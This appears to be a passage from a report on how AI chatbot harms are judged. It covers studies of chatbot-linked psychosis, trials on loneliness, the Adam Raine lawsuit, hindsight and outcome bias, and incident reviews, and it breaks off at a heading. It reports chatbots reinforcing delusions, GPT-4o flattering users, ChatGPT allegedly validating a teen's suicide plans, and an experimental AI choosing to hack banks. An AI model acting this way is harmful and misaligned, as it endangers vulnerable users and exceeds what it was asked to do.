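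*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that such reports can suggest how harm might happen but cannot establish that it does. Studies of chat logs have a similar limit. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, covers an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions. The analysis is good evidence of how the chatbots behaved, but it included only users already known to have had delusions, so it cannot show how many people stayed well after similar conversations.

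Hospital records cover far more people. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Østergaard's group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often by making their delusions worse. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Both numbers are probably too low, because nobody had systematically asked patients about chatbots. Comparing them would also be a mistake, because doctors have more reason to record a delusion about ChatGPT than a pleasant chat with it.

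According to the university's page, the study does not document a causal relationship. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in an international database of AI incidents, nevertheless treats the same study as a record of harm that AI caused. It states that chatbot use "has directly led" to worsening conditions and even suicides. Anyone who counts entries in that database will therefore count this as an established harm.

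*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the largest American study of this kind, covers 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013 percent, as having "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had worsened their psychotic symptoms. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3.

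This was a first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28 (61 percent), compared with 18 percent of psychotic patients who had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also arise because a psychiatrist has more reason to ask about chatbots when a new patient has a sudden, unexplained psychosis than when the psychiatrist has treated the patient for ten years. A first psychotic episode also does not mean that they had been well before, since 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication.

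Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became notorious for flattering its users. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have fallen after that date. The excess could be due to GPT-4o, but by then far more people were using chatbots and doctors had started to hear about AI psychosis. Bergson and colleagues say their study design cannot establish causation.

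The paper also says that its 0.013 percent "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages. The similarity is a coincidence, because the first figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, the second is a share of all users in a single week, and the third is a share of messages. None of them compares people who used a chatbot with similar people who did not.

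### What the trials found

In a randomised trial, people's distress cannot affect who gets the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 participants were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

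Participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study, but they also spent less time with other people. It is hard to tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because all nine groups used it. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

People worry most about the finding that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, averaging from 1 to 28 minutes a day, so this part of the trial is observational, and these problems may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Voice users were a little less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time on ChatGPT, but voice also made people stay longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice against 4.4 with text. Someone who types for six minutes a day is therefore probably a keener user than someone who talks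 for six, so matching them on time spent undoes the randomization.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to observing a world without chatbots. They randomly assigned about half of 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to give them up for one day, using a browser extension that blocked dozens of AI services. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average user from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

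This trial is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some of those who gave it up asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

The finding has several weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and they reported their own loneliness. About 26 percent of the control group left before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the group that gave up AI. If the additional people who left the control group were about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, their absence could explain the entire effect. That would be a large difference, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI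 for $40 a week, who may be the users who benefit least from it.

A trial can also find that a chatbot helps. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to an AI designed to support well-being became less lonely over a semester, but so did students without it, as they settled in and made friends. The control group made it clear that only the small additional fall in loneliness could be credited to the AI. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a therapy chatbot, with no control group. Their depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, nine times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. But everyone had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety at the start, and people who join a study when they feel especially bad tend to improve whatever they do. A before-and-after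 comparison is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot helps people, just as it is weak evidence that one harms them.

These trials can measure small changes across many users, but none could have detected the rare, severe harm that case reports describe. If a chatbot set off a manic episode in 1 of every 10,000 users a year, a 28-day trial with 981 people would have to be repeated about 130 times before researchers could expect to see one case. Among 900 million users, the same risk would mean 90,000 manic episodes a year.

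### The dispute over Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in spring 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and gradually began confiding in it. They say it isolated him from his family, presented itself as the only one who understood him, and eventually validated his suicide plans. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, but the company never stopped the conversations. The parents call his death the predictable result of design choices.

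OpenAI answered that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the parents quoted "selective portions" of his chats. The company submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the family and their lawyer accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery and safety.

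Most of these factual claims can be true together. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still encourage a teenager to keep his feelings from his parents. The counts are also less informative than they look, because some of the 1,275 mentions of suicide may come from the 100 or more referrals to a suicide helpline.

Adam's risk factors came before his use of ChatGPT, which is relevant but doesn't rule out ChatGPT as a cause. Many people have suicidal thoughts for years and do not die by suicide. If Adam was already vulnerable, he may have been more likely than another boy his age to die even without ChatGPT, and also more likely to be harmed by a bad reply. His earlier troubles and the chatbot could both have been necessary for the outcome, as with the *Courier*'s weak finances and lost search traffic.

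Investigators can settle some of this with a complete log. It proves that he used ChatGPT, whereas for other harms investigators often cannot establish that a person was exposed to the product. They can also see what ChatGPT replied and when, whether it discouraged him from talking to his family, and whether its replies changed as the conversations grew longer. The 200 flags are also relevant to the separate question of whether OpenAI acted reasonably, since they suggest that its software had detected the danger.

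Reading the whole log matters because excerpts can mislead in either direction. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk in chatbot conversations usually builds up over days or weeks and rarely has a single tipping point. A lawyer for one side could pick ten messages from such a log that make ChatGPT look cruel, and a lawyer for the other could pick ten that make it look caring.

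No log contains the conversation that would have happened otherwise. Engineers could give Adam's messages to a safer model and read its replies, but the simulation would stop being reliable after the first exchange or so, because each of his messages responded to what ChatGPT had just written. After a different reply, he might have written something else, or put the phone down and spoken to someone at home. The log also leaves out most of his life away from the screen. If he never told a friend how he felt, the log can't show whether he would have done so without a chatbot to talk to.

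### The precedent of social media

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether social media harms teenagers, and they still disagree despite having much more data than exists on chatbots. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety among adolescents since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in a review in *Nature* that most studies find no effect, small effects or mixed results. She wrote that any link over time may arise because young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or differently.

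Perlis and colleagues summarise credible evidence on both sides of the debate over whether social media use contributes to depression. A meta-analysis found moderate associations between the two in adolescents and young adults, and a few longitudinal studies suggest that the social media use comes first. But another meta-analysis found no benefit from giving up social media, and two randomised trials found extremely modest benefits.

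More data did not settle the argument, in part because the two sides are partly asking different questions. Trials measure what happens when one person gives up social media for a few weeks. Haidt's claim is about the effect of nearly all teenagers moving their social lives onto phones. A girl who quits alone may feel worse because her friends are still there, even if all of them would be happier without it. A trial that randomises individuals misses this spillover. Facebook's college-by-college launch in the 2000s came closer to the right comparison, but it involved older students and a much simpler product.

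They can also read the same number differently. If 15 percent of teenagers have symptoms above some threshold for depression, and social media worsens everyone's symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations, the share rises to about 17.5 percent, assuming symptoms follow a bell curve. A sceptic can fairly call 0.1 a very small effect, while a parent can fairly object that it puts one more teenager in every 40 above the threshold.

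The historical trend can't show which of them is right, because smartphones spread through rich countries at about the same time and other things changed too. Studies often relied on teenagers' unreliable estimates of their own screen time and counted an hour of messaging friends the same as an hour of watching strangers. The two sides also worry about different mistakes. Haidt thinks that waiting for conclusive proof would expose more children to harm, while Odgers fears that blaming phones will distract people from the real causes of the distress.

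Chatbot researchers face most of the same obstacles and may have less time. Zhao and colleagues point out that as fewer people remain who don't use AI, it becomes harder to study what happens when someone starts. Researchers can still pay people to stop for two weeks, but that won't show what someone who has confided in a chatbot since the age of 12 would have been like without one.

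## How does knowing the outcome distort judgement of the decision?

People who know that a decision ended badly tend to think the result was easier to foresee than it was, and to rate the decision lower than they would have after a good result. Psychologists have found such distortions in students, doctors and judges, though the average effect is modest and a recent attempt to reproduce the best-known experiment failed. This matters for AI because outsiders rarely examine a company's launch closely until something has gone wrong.

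### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003, reported the first experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as the actual outcome.

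Fischhoff had students read the same passage about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate how likely each outcome was. Students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38 percent, compared with 21 percent in the uninformed group. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. In every one, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the uninformed group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

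He then told other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the average gain was still 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess the answers of people who had not known the ending, the gain was 8.7. This last task is closest to judging an AI company, because a critic has to work out how a launch looked to engineers who did not know what would follow.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people, which would put the average informed person's estimate above those of about 73 percent of uninformed people. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all its comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*,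 an entry in a database of replications, lists a second failed attempt from 2024, but its description is so similar to the Brazilian study's that the two may report the same data.

### A flood in Duluth

Fischhoff's students only estimated probabilities, whereas Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to decide whether someone had been negligent.

The 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, listened to a half-hour recording with slides about the city of Duluth, which had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when no boats used the river. Ice or debris could lodge under the lowered bridge and dam the river, and an operator could raise the bridge to prevent a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage.

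The participants had to apply a rule that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It requires a precaution if its cost, $B$, is less than the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B < P \times L.$$

With these figures, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10 percent.

The foresight group heard a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The hindsight group heard a trial in which the city had not hired one. A barge and blocks of ice had lodged under the bridge during its first winter, causing a flood that damaged a bakery. The same six witnesses gave almost the same evidence, and the judge told participants to use only the information available when the city made its choice. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked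 them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently.

| Group | Thought the precaution warranted |
|---|---|
| Foresight | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Hindsight | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Hindsight with extra warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most people in the hindsight group therefore found the city negligent for a choice that three-quarters of the foresight group would have made. The foresight group probably had the better argument. According to one witness, the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 percent. If a flood required both high water and debris, as this one did, the yearly chance was below 10 percent. But Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people judging in foresight can also err, because they may underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet.

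The groups were small, so the margins of error are wide. Combining the two trial groups, the difference between foresight and hindsight was 33 points, with a margin of about 22. The extra warning lowered the share by 2 points, with a margin of about 27, so this experiment alone cannot rule out that such warnings remove most of the bias. The participants were also students who decided alone, and people may be more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting.

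### Good decisions that end badly

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. It can appear even when nobody doubts the probabilities, whereas in Duluth, people who knew about the flood gave it a higher probability. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 in a series of experiments, the first of which had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of that first experiment with 692 participants.

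All the participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. In one version he decided to go ahead, and in another his physician did. Half the participants then read that the operation had succeeded, and half that it had failed. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

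Participants rated the physician's decision to operate 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. The decision was the same whatever the outcome, and it was a good one. If survivors could expect to reach 70, the operation gave the patient an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. The bias also appeared among the 44 participants who said that people should not consider the outcome.

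Aiyer and colleagues had no group that read the story without an ending, so they could not tell whether failure had lowered the ratings or success had raised them. Some of the gap may come from undeserved praise, which would benefit a company whose reckless launch happened to go well.

Knowing the outcome also distorts professionals' judgement. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They made a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. Making the injury permanent lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. Making it temporary raised the share by 28 points. The study does not establish whether the reviewers thought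 the worse injuries were easier to foresee or were simply harsher about them.

### How large the bias is, and whether judges share it

Hindsight bias is smaller on average across many experiments than the Duluth result suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups are of equal size. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The effect was larger for almanac-style questions of fact than for real events and case histories, which are more relevant here.

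Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0 and 27 percent of people, depending on the task and the outcome. The 33-point gap in Duluth is above that range, and small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Still, a bias that changes one verdict in ten could decide a close case.

Some researchers now think that psychologists have overstated how general hindsight bias is. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study of 351 researchers who had presented posters at conferences. The study found that those who had registered their predictions in advance were no less prone to feel that they had expected their results all along, although preregistration should have reduced this tendency. Whether the bias appears also depends on what researchers measure. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight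 bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before learning it.

Results for judges are mixed too. In a 2001 article, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgement. Judges who learned how an appeals court had ruled were more likely to say they would have predicted that ruling.

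The same three researchers later found a task on which judges did much better. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich asked 900 state and federal judges whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search. Some judges decided before the search and others after learning what it had uncovered. Knowing the result distorted their estimates of how likely the search had been to succeed, but the two groups ruled similarly. Ordinary people seem to find it harder to set the outcome aside. Kamin and Rachlinski cite an experiment in which students and people called for jury service were more sympathetic to someone suing over an illegal search if the police had found nothing.

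Decades of case law on which facts justify a search may help judges resist hindsight when they rule on one. Judges have far fewer precedents on what counts as reasonable care in releasing a chatbot, so they may find it harder to resist hindsight in those cases.

### Why people can't forget the ending

Fischhoff's explanation is that people who learn an outcome immediately fit it into everything else they know about the event, then reconstruct the past from this altered memory. In early 1972, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's coming visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not.

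People also build a story in which the outcome follows naturally from earlier events. In the passage about Nepal, students read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who had read of a British victory rated the importance of this detail 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. The first group presumably thought it explained why the British won. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which can hide all the places where someone entering from the front could get lost.

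Third, knowing the outcome makes warnings that came true stand out from those that did not. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote in her book on the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event. Before the attack, it was one of many signals with conflicting meanings.

The Israeli army apparently uses an exercise that shows how much knowing the outcome can distort judgement. In 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack that many Israelis still regard as a gross intelligence failure. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes how trainee intelligence officers receive reports very like those available before the war, disguised so that the trainees cannot recognise them. Year after year, they fail to predict the attack. Gordon heard this from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps, so it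 is an anecdote, not a published experiment. But the exercise comes closer to a fair test of the original analysts than asking people who know what happened.

### What a warning sign is worth

After a harmful launch, investigators often find a worried email or a bad test result from the weeks before. How strongly such a warning predicts harm depends on how often similar warnings also appear before launches that do no harm.

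Suppose that 2 percent of launches are bad. A certain warning sign, such as a safety researcher's written objection, precedes 90 percent of the bad launches and 40 percent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 launches, 20 are bad and 18 of those have the sign. Another 980 are harmless and 392 of those have it. The probability that a launch with the sign is bad is therefore

$$\frac{18}{18 + 392} \approx 0.044.$$

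The warning raises the risk of a bad launch from 2 percent to about 4 percent. Someone who studies only the 20 bad launches will see that 18 of them had the warning and may conclude that the company ignored an obvious danger. Nobody has any reason to open the files on the 392 warnings that were not followed by a bad launch.

Investigators who will accept any warning sign are almost certain to find one. If ten signs each appear independently before 40 percent of harmless launches, at least one appears before 99.4 percent of those launches.

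A 4 percent risk can still be too high to ignore. Suppose a bad launch does $30 million of damage, and an extra month of testing would prevent it at a cost of $1 million. Without any information about signs, the expected loss is $600,000, which is less than the cost of the test. With the sign, it is about $1.3 million, so under Hand's rule the company would be negligent to skip the test, even though about 96 percent of launches with this sign turn out to be harmless.

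The same reasoning applies to the more than 200 mentions of suicide that OpenAI's system flagged in Adam Raine's conversations. We can't tell how well such a count predicts harm without knowing how many other users had as many flags and came to no harm. But when a death is possible, a precaution that takes little effort, such as having a person review the conversation, might have been justified even if the count was a weak predictor.

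### When nothing goes wrong

Hindsight can also make a decision look safer than it was. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Those flights all landed safely, and managers took this as a sign that the design could tolerate the damage. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who did not.

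After a near miss, people tend to notice that nothing terrible happened more than that it nearly did. Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, and she escapes harm because her sister happens to be a nurse. The company may record her as a satisfied customer. Even a long clean record can be weak evidence of safety. If a company releases ten models, each with an independent 10 percent chance of causing serious harm, there is about a 35 percent chance that none of them will.

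Precautions that work are easy to dismiss as unnecessary. Suppose the true chance of a flood in Duluth was 15 percent a year and the city did hire the operator. That would be a good decision, because it would save an average of $150,000 a year for $100,000. But the city would still have about a 20 percent chance of going ten winters without a dangerous blockage, in which case it would have spent $1 million without preventing a flood. If a barge did get stuck and the operator raised the bridge, there would be no flood then either, and the only evidence that he had prevented one might be a line in a logbook.

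An AI company that delays a model for three months to fix a fault is in a similar position. Its investors can see how much revenue the delay lost, but nobody can count the injuries it prevented. If critics blame the company for every harm and investors blame it for every delay, its decision whether to delay may depend mainly on which group it hears from more often.

### Whom people blame when an AI system does harm

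Critics also have to decide whose decision they are judging. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses and how much it was to blame.

When a user had asked the AI only to make money and it chose to hack the banks, participants put most of the responsibility on the AI. On average, they rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss, and 78 and 45 for blame. When the user had told the AI to hack the banks, the pattern reversed, with blame ratings of 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. Participants blamed people more than machines for the same conduct. An AI that chose to hack after being asked to make money was rated 74 for blame,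 while a human who did the same at an AI's request was rated 94.

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had not run the tests. Participants judged the company about equally responsible in both, which suggests that they did not think skipping the tests excused it. But the user was malicious in the first version and innocent in the second. Participants may have shifted some blame from the company to the malicious user, which would hide a difference between how they judged knowing about the risk and failing to test for it.

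Participants also thought that the developer who had seen the test results was better placed than the user or the AI to foresee the loss. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this judgement may concern the general danger that the AI could help attack banks, rather than this user's particular hack. The distinction also matters in real cases, because a chatbot company can know that some users will be suicidal without being able to tell beforehand which of them a bad reply will harm.

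The way an investigator describes a system can also affect the result. In the fifth experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. The user again asked only for money, but the rating for how far the user had caused the loss fell from 51 to 25. A diagram with more components could make any one person look less responsible.

These experiments do not test hindsight bias, because every participant knew the hack had happened. To test it, researchers would need another group to judge the same release without knowing how it ended.

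### Helping reviewers to judge fairly

Warning people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it hardly works. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which urging people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers did not help either. Gordon compares hindsight to an optical illusion, which people still see even when they know it is an illusion.

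Making people consider other outcomes has worked better in some experiments, provided the task took some effort. In the successful studies that Kamin and Rachlinski cite, participants had to state reasons why things might have gone differently or list facts that supported other outcomes, whereas the jurors in Duluth only had to think about other outcomes. In the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, however, the studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects on average.

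The order in which a reviewer judges a decision with and without hindsight may affect later judgements. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged the same events both with hindsight and as if they did not know the outcome, in different orders. Two weeks later, they tried again to judge as if they did not know the outcome. Those who had ended the first session with hindsight gave the true outcome a 63 percent chance, compared with 54 percent for those who had ended it by setting the outcome aside. Just before writing a conclusion, a reviewer might therefore judge the decision again as if the launch had not yet happened.

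Hiding the outcome from reviewers should be the best way to keep it from distorting their judgement. A company or regulator could give them the documents from before a launch, with the names disguised, and ask whether they would have approved it. Some files should come from launches that went well, because reviewers who receive files only after disasters will guess that there was one. Someone who does not know the outcome should also choose the documents, or the emails that raised concerns will get too much prominence. No disguise is likely to work for a product as famous as ChatGPT. Some lawyers have proposed splitting trials so that jurors judge the conduct before they learn about the harm.

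Gordon reports that hindsight bias is usually stronger for bad outcomes than for good ones, but that this reverses when the outcome is the person's own. People who are responsible for a failure have a reason to believe that nobody could have foreseen it. A company may therefore judge its own launch too leniently, while outsiders judge the same launch too harshly. Blame-free reviews aim to make staff less defensive, so they address only the company's leniency.

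### When hindsight is rational

Hiding the outcome can remove evidence about the decision. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that bad outcomes can indicate bad decision-making, and that courts should consider how much weight to give them instead of only trying to keep them from jurors.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 launches are careless and have a 10 percent chance of causing harm, while the other 800 are careful and have a 2 percent chance. We would then expect 20 careless launches and 16 careful ones to cause harm. Someone who knows only that a launch did harm should raise the probability that it was careless from 20 percent to about 56 percent. If it did no harm, the probability falls only to about 19 percent, so the absence of harm is very weak evidence that the company was careful.

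But the outcome is evidence only about what the reviewer doesn't already know. If the files show that the company ran every test a careful company would run, the launch was probably one of the 16, and the harm is no longer a reason to call it careless. In Aiyer and colleagues' experiment, participants knew the patient's prospects and the risk of death. They learned almost nothing more from the operation's failure about whether choosing it had been wise, but they still rated the decision lower.

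An outcome can also be good evidence about future risk but irrelevant to whether an earlier decision was right. Imagine an engineer in Duluth who thought there was a 70 percent chance that the yearly risk of a flood was 5 percent, and a 30 percent chance that it was 15 percent. Her overall estimate was 8 percent, so she advised against hiring an operator. After a flood in the first winter, she should give more weight to the higher figure, which raises her estimate to almost 11 percent. She would now be right to recommend an operator for the following winter, but her earlier advice was still right because she could not have known about the flood when she gave it.

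This defence does not cover a company that could have had the information earlier, as Google could have by running a trial of AI Overviews before launch. A reviewer should compare the cost of such a trial with the harm that seemed possible at the time.

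## What do incident reviews find, and what do they miss?

Incident reviews are good at explaining how a particular failure happened, but they often miss harm that doesn't come from a single identifiable event. An incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system's use or malfunction led to harm, so someone has to notice the event and connect it to the system before a review can begin. People who review AI failures often take aviation as their model, but aviation investigators rarely face this problem because a crash is obvious.

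### How crash investigators work

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, so it can criticise that agency too. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

Air accident investigators start by securing the evidence, including the wreckage, the maintenance records and the two recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound. The law restricts the release of cockpit recordings, partly so that pilots will accept being recorded. Investigators then match the recordings with radar and radio traffic to build a timeline, often accurate to the second. Next they look for contributing factors, which can be anything from a worn part to an airline's training programme. Finally, the investigating board publishes its findings and recommendations.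 American law keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages, so a court must reach its own conclusion from the underlying facts.

The board has used this method on an AI system. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

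*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that a later study could identify 24 sources of risk behind this crash because regulators had published detailed reports. Most AI incidents have no such reports.

### Why it made sense at the time

In his guide to investigating human error, Dekker (2017) contrasts an "old view", in which human error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a "new view", in which investigators start from the error and look for features of people's tools, tasks and workplace that explain it. He tells investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. In Tempe, an investigator who asks why the driver stopped watching the road will learn that Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and that managers rarely checked the recordings of drivers.

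Software companies use the same idea in blame-free post-mortems. After an outage, engineers write down what happened, assuming that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew. The person who typed the wrong command can then admit it without fear of being fired. Reconstructing what people could see at the time also helps guard against hindsight bias.

A blame-free review cannot settle whether a release was unreasonable, because even reckless decisions usually make sense to the people who make them. For example, a review can explain that an executive skipped a safety test to beat a rival without deciding whether that was acceptable. The public may then mistake the absence of blame for a finding that the company did nothing wrong.

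*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that investigators should treat public blame as information. For example, if people complain that they could not change a system's decisions, the system's design may have taken too much authority away from humans. The paper discusses a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, denied patients necessary care. Patients' families allege that the algorithm had a 90 percent error rate and that the company counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the decisions.

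Such complaints are a reasonable guide to where to look, but they are weak evidence of what happened. Suppose the 90 percent is the share of appeals that patients won. If patients appealed 100 of 10,000 denials, then 90 denials were wrong, and nobody has checked the 9,900 they didn't appeal. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 99.9 percent.

### Investigators find what they look for

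Many investigations aim to find a single root cause, although every cause has causes of its own. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice because its training data included an outdated guideline. The company missed the guideline because it had cut its data-checking team to save money during a price war. An engineer will probably stop at the guideline, which is easy to replace. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop at a familiar cause that they know how to fix.

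What incident reviews find also depends on investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used "complex linear" models, in which chains of cause and effect can combine. The causes that investigators identified reflected these assumptions, and organisations typically then set out to fix those causes. A similar criticism published by IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, adds that investigators rarely recognise the model they are using.

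Even a major accident may not correct a mistaken theory because, as Reiman and Rollenhagen point out, people can explain the accident in hindsight as fitting that theory. Identifying a cause also does not guarantee that anyone will deal with it. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg (2010) found that considerations other than the causes identified also shape the remedies.

Reviewers can stop at the first cause they expect to find, and so wrongly blame an AI deployment or wrongly clear it. After a death like Adam Raine's, a software engineer will look for flaws in the chatbot and probably find some, while a psychiatrist will look for earlier illness and may find that too. Either could stop there with a plausible explanation. A review team therefore needs people who start from different assumptions and who ask what evidence would count against each explanation.

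### What the databases contain

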